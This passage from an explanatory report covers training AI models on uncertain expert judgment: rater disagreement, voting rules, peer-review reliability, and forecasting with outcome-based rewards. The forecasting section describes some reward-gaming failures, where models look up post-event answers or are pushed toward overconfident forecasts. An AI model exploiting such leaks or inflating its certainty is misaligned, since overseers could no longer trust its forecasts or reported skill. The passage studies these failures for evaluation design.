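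A simple majority of the three is right 79 percent of the time, which is worse than asking Ann alone. When Ann disagrees with both of the others, her vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for her answer and their two votes give odds of 2.25 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5) against it, so the odds are still 4 to 1 that she is right. A vote weighted by reliability therefore always gives Ann's answer and is right 90 percent of the time.

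The method fails if Bob and Carl share a blind spot, because they will agree often and look reliable. It also handles differences in values badly. If two of ten panel members always give more weight to poorer drivers, the method treats their dissent as error and discounts their votes. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to fix this by using each rater's group to filter out careless answers while keeping consistent disagreement between groups. It only works if somebody recorded the relevant groups.

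### Letting experts revise their answers

The Delphi method's rounds of revision should help when one expert knows something the others don't, provided the summary they see includes reasons as well as numbers. An expert who hears about the displaced traffic can change her forecast. But the experts can also converge on a popular mistake, and their revised answers are no longer independent, so the first-round answers are worth keeping too.

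A related exercise for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, suggests how much disagreement review can remove. Annotators reviewed cases where they had disagreed, and could correct an error or say that both answers were right. Before the review, they gave identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. Afterwards, they agreed on at least 72 percent for every question, counting cases where both answers were right. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. The annotators accepted each other's readings as valid and still disagreed, so more discussion would probably not have helped.

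### How often experts agree

Two large projects have measured agreement among the kind of experts whose judgments developers use to test and train models.

| | HealthBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| What experts judge | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Which of two pieces of work is better |
| Who judges | 186 physicians | Professionals from the relevant occupation |
| Size | 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases | 220 tasks |
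| Agreement between experts | Unanimous on 77.5% of cases | 70.8%, with half credit for some ties |
| Agreement between a grader model and an expert | About the same as between physicians | 65.7% |

The HealthBench figures come from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), an independent analysis of the physicians' verdicts. Physicians agreed 77.5 percent of the time, but they marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65 percent of cases. The analysis also cites a range of 55 to 75 percent from HealthBench's own paper, for agreement between physicians and between physicians and a model. That range probably reflects a different measure.

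Correcting for strict and lenient physicians would barely reduce the disagreement, because the physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. The criterion being applied explained 15.8 percent, and the other 81.8 percent came from the particular case or from chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much was chance.

Missing information seems to contribute more to disagreement among physicians than medical uncertainty does. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4 percent when the medical question itself was uncertain, and 13.2 percent when neither was true. Developers can therefore reduce disagreement by writing more complete questions, although these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

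OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers open-ended work such as legal documents, slide decks and engineering designs. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared unlabelled deliverables from models and human experts, taking over an hour per comparison on average. When two graders judged the same model's work, the researchers scored their agreement as 1 if their verdicts matched, 0 if they were opposite, and 0.5 if only one called a tie. The 70.8 percent agreement is an average of these scores, so it isn't comparable with the HealthBench figure.

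Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from an expert's. Experts' judgements therefore become a noisier training signal as the model approaches their level. The grader, based on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output.

An agreement rate can't show why people disagree. Leaving ties aside, two graders would agree 70.8 percent of the time if one deliverable really was better and each grader independently recognised it about 82 percent of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92 percent of the time. But the agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and about 82 percent of professionals wanted a short report while the rest wanted a detailed one. A larger panel would then pick the short report more reliably, but that report would be no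 better for those who wanted detail.

Collecting more ratings can help tell these cases apart. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes earlier work on judging whether one sentence implies another. Disagreement persisted as the researchers added raters, so noise alone couldn't explain it. Experts can also explain their choices, as GDPval's graders did.

### When a split panel becomes one number

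Suppose ten experts each give a memo 5 out of 10. Another memo gets a 9 from five experts and a 1 from the other five. Both average 5, so a reward based on the average is the same for a mediocre memo and a divisive one.

Majority votes lose even more information. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority scores on a five-point scale and found that the gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair was almost as large when raters strongly disagreed as when they agreed. The average gap was 1.57 points when the raters agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training reward models on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't solve this problem.

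Training the reward model to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score did help. Given one split pair and one agreed pair, the new model was 16 percentage points more likely than the standard model to identify which was which. A developer can also score a model on how well it predicts the spread of opinion. If 80 percent of experts approve of a memo and the model predicts 60 percent, the Manhattan distance, which adds the errors on "approve" and "disapprove", is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

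*Beyond Consensus* (2026) usefully distinguishes systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic part. Training on the whole distribution without separating the two would teach the model to reproduce the experts' slips as well as their values.

A model that predicts how experts will split still has to write one memo. It could ask the city which goal matters most, or set out the case for each. But Zhang and colleagues found that grader models tend to mark answers down for asking such questions, because the graders choose one answer as better even where people disagree.

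### Every voting rule gives something up

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, covers how to choose one answer for a divided group. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers who combine human feedback already use voting rules, usually without saying which. The paper gives an example with 23 voters, who could be experts ranking three memos.

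| Number of experts | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable rules give three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Memo C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- **Instant runoff** removes the memo with the fewest first places, which is C. Memo A then beats B by 12 to 11.
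- **Ranked pairs** compares the memos two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which is a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, so memo B wins.

Better rules can't remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out some modest requirements for a rule that combines rankings. It should work for any set of individual rankings and produce a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. And the group's choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rule that meets all of these requirements is to copy one person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual solution is to drop the last requirement and let other options affect the choice between A and B.

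Standard training gives up that requirement too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward models are usually fitted to pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which ranks answers as the Borda count does if it has enough data and can give each answer its own score. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, each memo wins one contest, so all three tie.

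A near-copy of one memo can change the Borda winner. Suppose the model also writes a reworded version of memo B, and the experts split evenly between the two versions. Memo B then scores 35.5 points and memo C scores 35, so B overtakes C although no expert has changed their mind. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so this could happen often. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

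Another option is to choose between the memos at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the mix on average. In the example, this "maximal lottery" picks B 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C 9 percent. It preserves some of the disagreement, but each city would still get one memo, chosen partly by luck.

These rules use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

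### Choosing whose verdict counts

If the disagreement is about values, a developer can at least choose openly whose judgment to follow. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system for this and tested it on toxicity ratings. Their data had 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators, who also gave details such as their gender, race and politics. The model learned to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, rather than how the majority would.

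The user chooses the make-up of a jury, for example by reserving six of twelve seats for women. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median jury's result. It also shows how often other juries of the same make-up would have decided differently.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the jury implied by the original data, and using them changed 14 percent of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined ratings.

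An average error of 0.62 is still large, so a predicted jury is a rough substitute for a real one. A policy panel would be much harder to simulate, because few experts have rated enough memos for a model to learn their views. The system also can't determine who deserves a seat. For the memo on charging drivers, the city council could decide how many seats go to economists, residents and people who drive to work, and voters could hold the council responsible for that choice.

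## How do human institutions certify expert work that cannot be checked?

A city that pays a consultant for a memo on road charging can't judge the advice when it arrives, and may not be able to ten years later. Buyers of expert services had this problem long before AI. Economists call such services credence goods, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts them with goods whose quality is easier to learn, such as clothes, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good often never learns how good it was.

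Even a visible result can mislead the buyer. In examples from *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001), a car runs just as well after a mechanic replaces brake shoes that weren't worn, and a patient is fine after a surgeon takes out a healthy appendix. A wisdom tooth can also start to hurt after a dentist correctly found nothing wrong with it.

### What each institution checks

Since buyers can't check the work, societies check a proxy for it, such as the person who did it or a sample of what they produced.

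| Institution | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and apprenticeship | Whether someone had the skill when they qualified | Whether they used it on this job, or still have it |
| Peer review | Whether a few specialists find the work sound and worthwhile | Faults that the specialists overlook or have no time to look for |
| Audit | Whether a sample of the work agrees with the records behind it | Problems outside the sample, and skilled deception |
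| Appeal | Whether a decision survives a second look at its reasons | Bad decisions that nobody contests |
| Second opinion | Whether another expert reaches the same verdict | Mistakes that both experts learned in training |
| Liability | Whether the work did harm that a court can recognise | Harm that is hard to prove, and needless work that did no visible damage |
| Reputation | Whether past clients were satisfied | Any quality that the clients couldn't judge |

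Licensing examiners mark a medical student's answers and assume that a student who does well will also do well with patients whose cases nobody reviews. Developers who train a model on checkable tasks similarly hope it will do well on tasks they can't check. Apprenticeship makes the assumption about students safer, because a supervisor watches the student work for years and sees the reasoning as well as the result.

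Reputation protects buyers least when they can't judge the work themselves, which is when they need it most. A driver who was sold brakes he didn't need will still recommend the mechanic if he never finds out. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a competitive market in which customers can't assess the service they need, even after buying it. They show that the market has no fraud-free equilibrium, so some cheating persists even though customers can shop around.

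Liability works better in theory. According to *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (2021), earlier models imply that an expert with no competitors won't cheat if the law makes the expert liable for doing too little. This requires someone to show that the expert did too little. A driver can do that if the brakes still fail after a repair, but a city that relied on a bad memo would have to show what a better memo would have led to, and nobody observed that outcome.

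### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review is the easiest of these institutions to test, because organisers can send the same work to two groups of reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did this with about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment and compares it with the first. In 2021 neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same paper.

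| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, which was only about a third better than chance. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 15 percent chance of acceptance by the other.

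Reviewers agreed least about the best work. At the 2021 conference, one committee picked 29 papers for talks and special mention and the other picked 25, with three in common. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports a similar result for grants. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 percent of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent for the best ones. This is a problem for using reviewers to train a strong model, because most of its work should fall in the range where they disagree.

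Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the 203 disputed papers about the disagreements and got answers for 99. The reviewer called the paper borderline in 48 percent of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45 percent, and conceded that the other committee was right in 7 percent. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

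Discussion between authors and reviewers hardly changed how well the committees agreed. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the discussion and 0.586 after it.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that a submission's other reviewers didn't share, after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers. They also compared the scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but the two were related among rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure, but this fits the other evidence that reviewers are better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work.

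Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal, because two committees that accepted papers based on how many references they had would agree perfectly but choose badly.

### Grant applications

Grant reviewers agree about as poorly. A team at the University of Wisconsin recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement in the scores or the written comments. One of the researchers said that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

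In related work by the same group, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After each panel had discussed the applications, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them. Discussion led each panel to a shared view, but that view differed from panel to panel. Measuring agreement only within panels would have made the process look fairly reliable.

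Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH eventually funded every proposal in the study, some at once and some after revision. The proposals therefore covered a narrow range of quality, and reviewers might agree more about a typical set of applications. But a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, also found low agreement, even though NIH had not funded half of the proposals.

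The largest recent dataset is more encouraging. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of the average score, meaning the share of its variation that comes from the applications themselves, was between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers often treat as good. Reviewers' stable habits, such as strictness, accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, much as the physician's identity mattered little in HealthBench. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

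More reviewers would help, at a price. If r is the correlation between two individual reviewers' scores, then for k reviewers:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

One Norwegian funder had an r of 0.29 even after trying to improve agreement. Three reviewers then give a reliability of 0.55, close to the correlation between the NeurIPS committees, and reaching 0.75 takes eight. Hesselberg and colleagues put the requirement at 6 to 15 reviewers per application for the values in earlier studies. (This assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.)

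Some studies find high agreement among reviewers. Reviewers of the European Union's Marie Curie grants agreed closely, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, perhaps partly because the proposals were so good. But if nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers can agree closely and still be unable to tell which is best.

### Repeating the work

Repeating a study with new data tests the finding without relying on reviewers' opinions. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes repeats of 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible. The original researchers had reported positive results in 97 of the studies. If those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have reappeared, but only 35 did. On average, the effects in the repeated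 studies were half as large as in the originals.

Later replications in other fields turned out somewhat better. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested claims from 164 papers and found that 49 percent held up by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction. By other reasonable standards, the figure ranged from 29 to 75 percent. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the new study may differ in an important way. But journals had accepted all of these papers, so passing peer review was weak evidence that a result would replicate.

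The project also had at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data behind each of 100 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They reached the original conclusion 74 percent of the time and the opposite one 2 percent of the time, and otherwise found no clear effect.

People could also predict which findings would replicate, with success rates of 76 and 78 percent for the two methods tested. Reviewers may therefore judge better when the question is narrow and the answer will later become known. Three automated methods weren't consistently effective, but the programme began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about how well the newest language models would review research.

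Replicating a sample of a field's studies is a kind of audit that shows how far to trust the rest. It only works for claims that somebody can test again, and it can't show whether a finding was worth having. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted successful replication better than the researchers' experience and expertise did, which casts some doubt on reputation as a signal.

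### When to trust an expert's intuition

Most of these institutions eventually rely on an experienced person's judgment. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nonetheless agree that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and enough practice and feedback for the expert to learn those cues.

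Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, and the test then tells them whether they were right. Stock traders don't, because any public cue that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early 20th-century physician was often right about which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. An expert's confidence doesn't distinguish these cases, because people can feel sure without having any skill.

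The political scientist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-term political forecasts over about fifteen years. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. This result fits Kahneman and Klein's theory, since such forecasts concern irregular events and the answers come late. But it doesn't independently test the theory, because they infer from the experts' failure that large historical events are too complex to forecast.

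The same person can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors, for example, are good at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices, but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A transport expert might predict next month's traffic well but have no special skill at predicting whether voters will still support a charge in ten years. A developer could use the expert's verdicts as a training signal for traffic forecasts and look for other evidence on voter support.

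Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality test scores, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. A reward model trained on an expert's verdicts could be more accurate than the expert for the same reason, but it would still copy any mistake the expert makes consistently.

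### What carries over to AI systems

Audits carry over best to AI. A developer can pay several experts to spend days on each memo in a random sample of a model's work, and can run the model repeatedly on the same task to see how much its advice varies. Testing a model before release resembles licensing, with the advantage that every copy of the model is the same. But the studies of small models found little transfer from mathematics to law or medicine, so passing an exam may reveal less about a model than about a person.

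Audits deter people partly through fear. An accountant who knows that one file in a hundred gets a thorough check, and that fraud would end her career, has good reason to be honest in all of them. Training rewards, however, affect a model only through the outputs that someone scores. If a model invents a source in one memo in a thousand and experts examine one memo in a hundred, they will see about one invented source for every 100,000 memos the model writes. In a large sample, that is enough to estimate how often the model invents sources, but probably too few to train it to stop.

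Liability and reputation depend on someone having something to lose, and with AI work that is the developer or the consultant who signs an AI-written memo. Both have good reason to pay for audits, though only where a court or a client could eventually recognise bad work. A model that does thousands of jobs can build a track record quickly, but that record may no longer apply after an update.

Second opinions and peer review need reviewers who make different mistakes, and grader models tend to make the same ones. Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistent reviewers because variation can keep a whole class of papers from losing out every time. Other good venues published more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. If every venue used the same grader model, a paper with a feature that the model wrongly marks down would fail everywhere. An appeal would help only if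 a person or a very different model decided it.

Human review is also slow. In 2021, more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers spent about four months on 9,122 NeurIPS submissions, and still reached the inconsistent results described above. A model could write that many papers far faster than people could review them, so a developer who wanted even this level of scrutiny would have to limit how much work the model submits or have experts read only a sample.

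## Can outcomes that arrive later train a model?

Some judgments need no reviewer because later events show whether they were right. If a transport expert says there is a 70 percent chance that traffic will fall by a tenth within a year of a new road charge, anyone can count the cars a year later. The forecast takes judgment because no program can look up the answer today, but the later label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Forecasting is therefore the cleanest test of whether late outcomes can train a model. It also avoids the problem of the missing counterfactual, because a forecaster only has to predict what will happen, not what would have happened otherwise.

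### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show that a 70 percent forecast was right, so the scoring has to work on average. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

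If the expert believes 0.7 and reports p, her expected penalty is:

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The right-hand side shows that any report other than 0.7 raises her expected penalty. The last column of the table uses the plain gap as the penalty instead of the squared gap.

| Report | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty with a plain gap |
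|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain gap, the expert scores best by claiming certainty she doesn't have, and a model trained on that score would learn to do the same. Another proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 100 percent for something that doesn't happen scores minus infinity, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

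A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Researchers measure calibration error by sorting forecasts into bands and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each. But if half of all events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, even though her forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and this separation.

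### From old news to a training signal

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version of the training pipeline in *Future-as-Label*. They pick a date and collect news articles published up to then, dropping any without a clear publication time. A program uses these articles to write yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes should be known later. The model in training sees only the collected news and gives a probability for each question. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and decides what happened, without seeing the forecast. The researchers discard questions it can't settle with confidence.

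The reward is the log score, and training uses GRPO with four forecasts per question. Because the events have already happened, training doesn't have to wait for their outcomes, but the model still has to forecast as if they were in the future.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 such questions dated July 2024 to January 2025, then tested it on questions from February 2025 onwards.

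| Forecaster | Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Median of seven forecasts by the same model | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The Brier score improved by 27 percent and the calibration error halved. People write the questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so the gain isn't limited to the style of the automatic questions. On 500 questions from the researchers' own pipeline, the improvement was smaller, about 19 percent. The starting score of 0.247 was also barely better than always answering 50 percent. The researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose data tool produced the training questions.

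This model learned from articles that somebody else had collected. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to do its own searching and to forecast each event on several dates as the news developed, so 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket gave 3,965 training examples. They score multiple-choice questions by adding up the squared errors for every option, which gives higher numbers than for yes-or-no questions. The untrained model's error was 0.731. Training with one date per event reduced it to 0.668, and training with several dates reduced it to 0.626. The advantage of several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. On average, the trained model still did much worse than the market's crowd, which gave the eventual outcome about one and a half times as much probability.

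Ye and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Switching to the articles that the trained model had found improved either model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. With no articles, the trained model was still 0.035 better. This suggests to me that much of what it learned was how to turn a question into a better probability.

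If a model trains on questions about events that haven't happened yet, there are no answers to hide from it. In Han, Zhang and colleagues' *FutureWorld* (2026), a system collects about 2,047 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range on a certain date. The model searches the web and makes its forecasts at 8 p.m. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the answers, assigns the rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds. This daily schedule only works for questions that resolve within about a day.

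### A lead of 0.002

In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to search and forecast on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools (lower is better). They rank their model ahead of every frontier model tested but also call the gap to Opus a near-tie, so it is easy to read too much into the ranking.

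Suppose two forecasters differ by ten points on a typical question, say 55 and 65 percent for an event whose true chance is 60 percent. The difference between their Brier scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.1 per question. Over 265 independent questions, luck alone would typically produce an average difference of about 0.006, three times the reported lead. Detecting a lead that small would take about 10,000 questions.

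Both scores are also worse than 0.25, the score a model would get by answering 50 percent every time. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10 and 90 percent, but they were still partly predictable, since the market scored 0.189. The researchers hid the market price from the models during these tests. When they showed it, every model's score moved close to the market's, but none reliably beat it.

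The study still supports the more modest claim that training improved the small model. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, the share of questions it answered rose from 79 percent to nearly all, and it matched Opus 4.5 at about 5 percent of the cost per question.

### How outcome training goes wrong

A model that finds an article published after the event can look up the answer instead of forecasting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem discredited early claims of expert-level forecasting. Some test events had happened before the model's training data ended, and some searches returned documents written after the result. Some studies also drew strong conclusions from very small samples.

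Leaks can matter even when they are rare. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored slightly better than expert forecasters on past questions, with leaks in 1.65 percent of its search results. If a forecaster reads 20 results per question and leaks occur independently, more than a quarter of the questions would have at least one. Afifi and colleagues filter search results by blocking prediction-market sites, dropping pages dated after the cutoff, and having a language model judge what remains. Ye and colleagues train only on events after their model's public release, which is safer than relying on the stated end date of the model's training data.

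The usual version of GRPO can push a model's forecasts towards 0 or 1 even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, which favours honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the model's forecasts are all close to 0.7. Under the Brier score, a forecast one percentage point higher earns about 0.006 more if the event happens and about 0.014 less if it doesn't. These differences balance on average, because 0.7 × 0.006 equals 0.3 × 0.014. But GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which makes both differences the same size. Training then pushes the forecasts up 70% of the time and down equally hard 30% of the time, so they drift towards certainty.

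Bereket and Leskovec showed this result for yes-or-no questions, and Ye and colleagues extended it to questions with several options. In their experiments, the division steadily worsened the Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The fix is to subtract the group's average without dividing, as Turtel and colleagues also did.

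Each outcome depends partly on luck. An event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen 30 percent of the time, and training then rewards a forecaster who said 50 percent over one who said 70. It takes about 84 independent questions of this kind to tell the two forecasters apart, if we want the 70 percent forecaster's average lead to be twice its standard error.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much this noise hurts by training three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first copy learned from the correct answers. For the second, Levy treated each answer as a percentage probability, flipped a coin with that weighting, and scored the model against the result, either 0 or 100. The third was rewarded only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the copy trained on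 correct answers was right about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 67.5 percent for the format-only copy and 65 percent for the coin-flip copy, so the coin flips taught the model nothing useful.

In another of Levy's experiments, models trained on the outcomes of real events ended up answering 50 percent to every question. Levy noted in October 2026 that these runs still divided by the standard deviation, which weakens the results. In the other studies, models did learn from about 1,000 to 5,000 events, so luck seems to slow training without stopping it.

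A model can also be rewarded for bad reasoning if its forecast happens to be accurate. Afifi and colleagues publish a transcript in which their trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model researched his 2024 campaign and listed "Whether Trump would change approach if elected 2024" among its uncertainties. It gave a probability of 20 percent, the question resolved as no, and the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

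**Correlated questions.** Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for the market across 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished. The forecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won. But a single correct view about the national mood could explain most of that. If the errors in the 16 races had a correlation of 0.3, the races would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

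Training data has the same problem. Cryptocurrency and finance make up 34 percent of Afifi and colleagues' training questions, and in a rising market a model could get high rewards just by learning to predict that prices will go up. Ye and colleagues' 3,965 examples cover only 1,028 outcomes. Testing on later events, as these studies do, reveals this kind of shortcut only if conditions have changed by then. Han and colleagues reduce the problem by balancing subjects and removing similar questions each day.

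### Models against expert forecasters

The human standard is usually either superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, or Metaculus's professional forecasters, called Pros.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Best AI systems against superforecasters' forecasts from 2024 | No statistically clear difference for several systems |
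| Metaculus, second quarter of 2025 | Team of bots against team of Pros, 93 questions | Bots behind by 20.03 points per question |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Same, 99 questions | Bots behind by 1.25 points |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Same | Bots behind by 0.26 points |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Hundreds of human and AI entrants | AIs came first, second and fifth |

AI forecasting improved faster than the testers expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated the remaining gap at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress, and extrapolated parity for November 2026. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

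That comparison has weaknesses, which the institute acknowledges. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the newest models answered different questions from the humans, and the scores need a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone, although discussion and updating improve their forecasts. That objection is relevant even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer.

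Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for some questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entrants as of 11 August 2026 and found that none reliably beat the price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't either. If an AI system matches experts on these questions, both could therefore be following the market.

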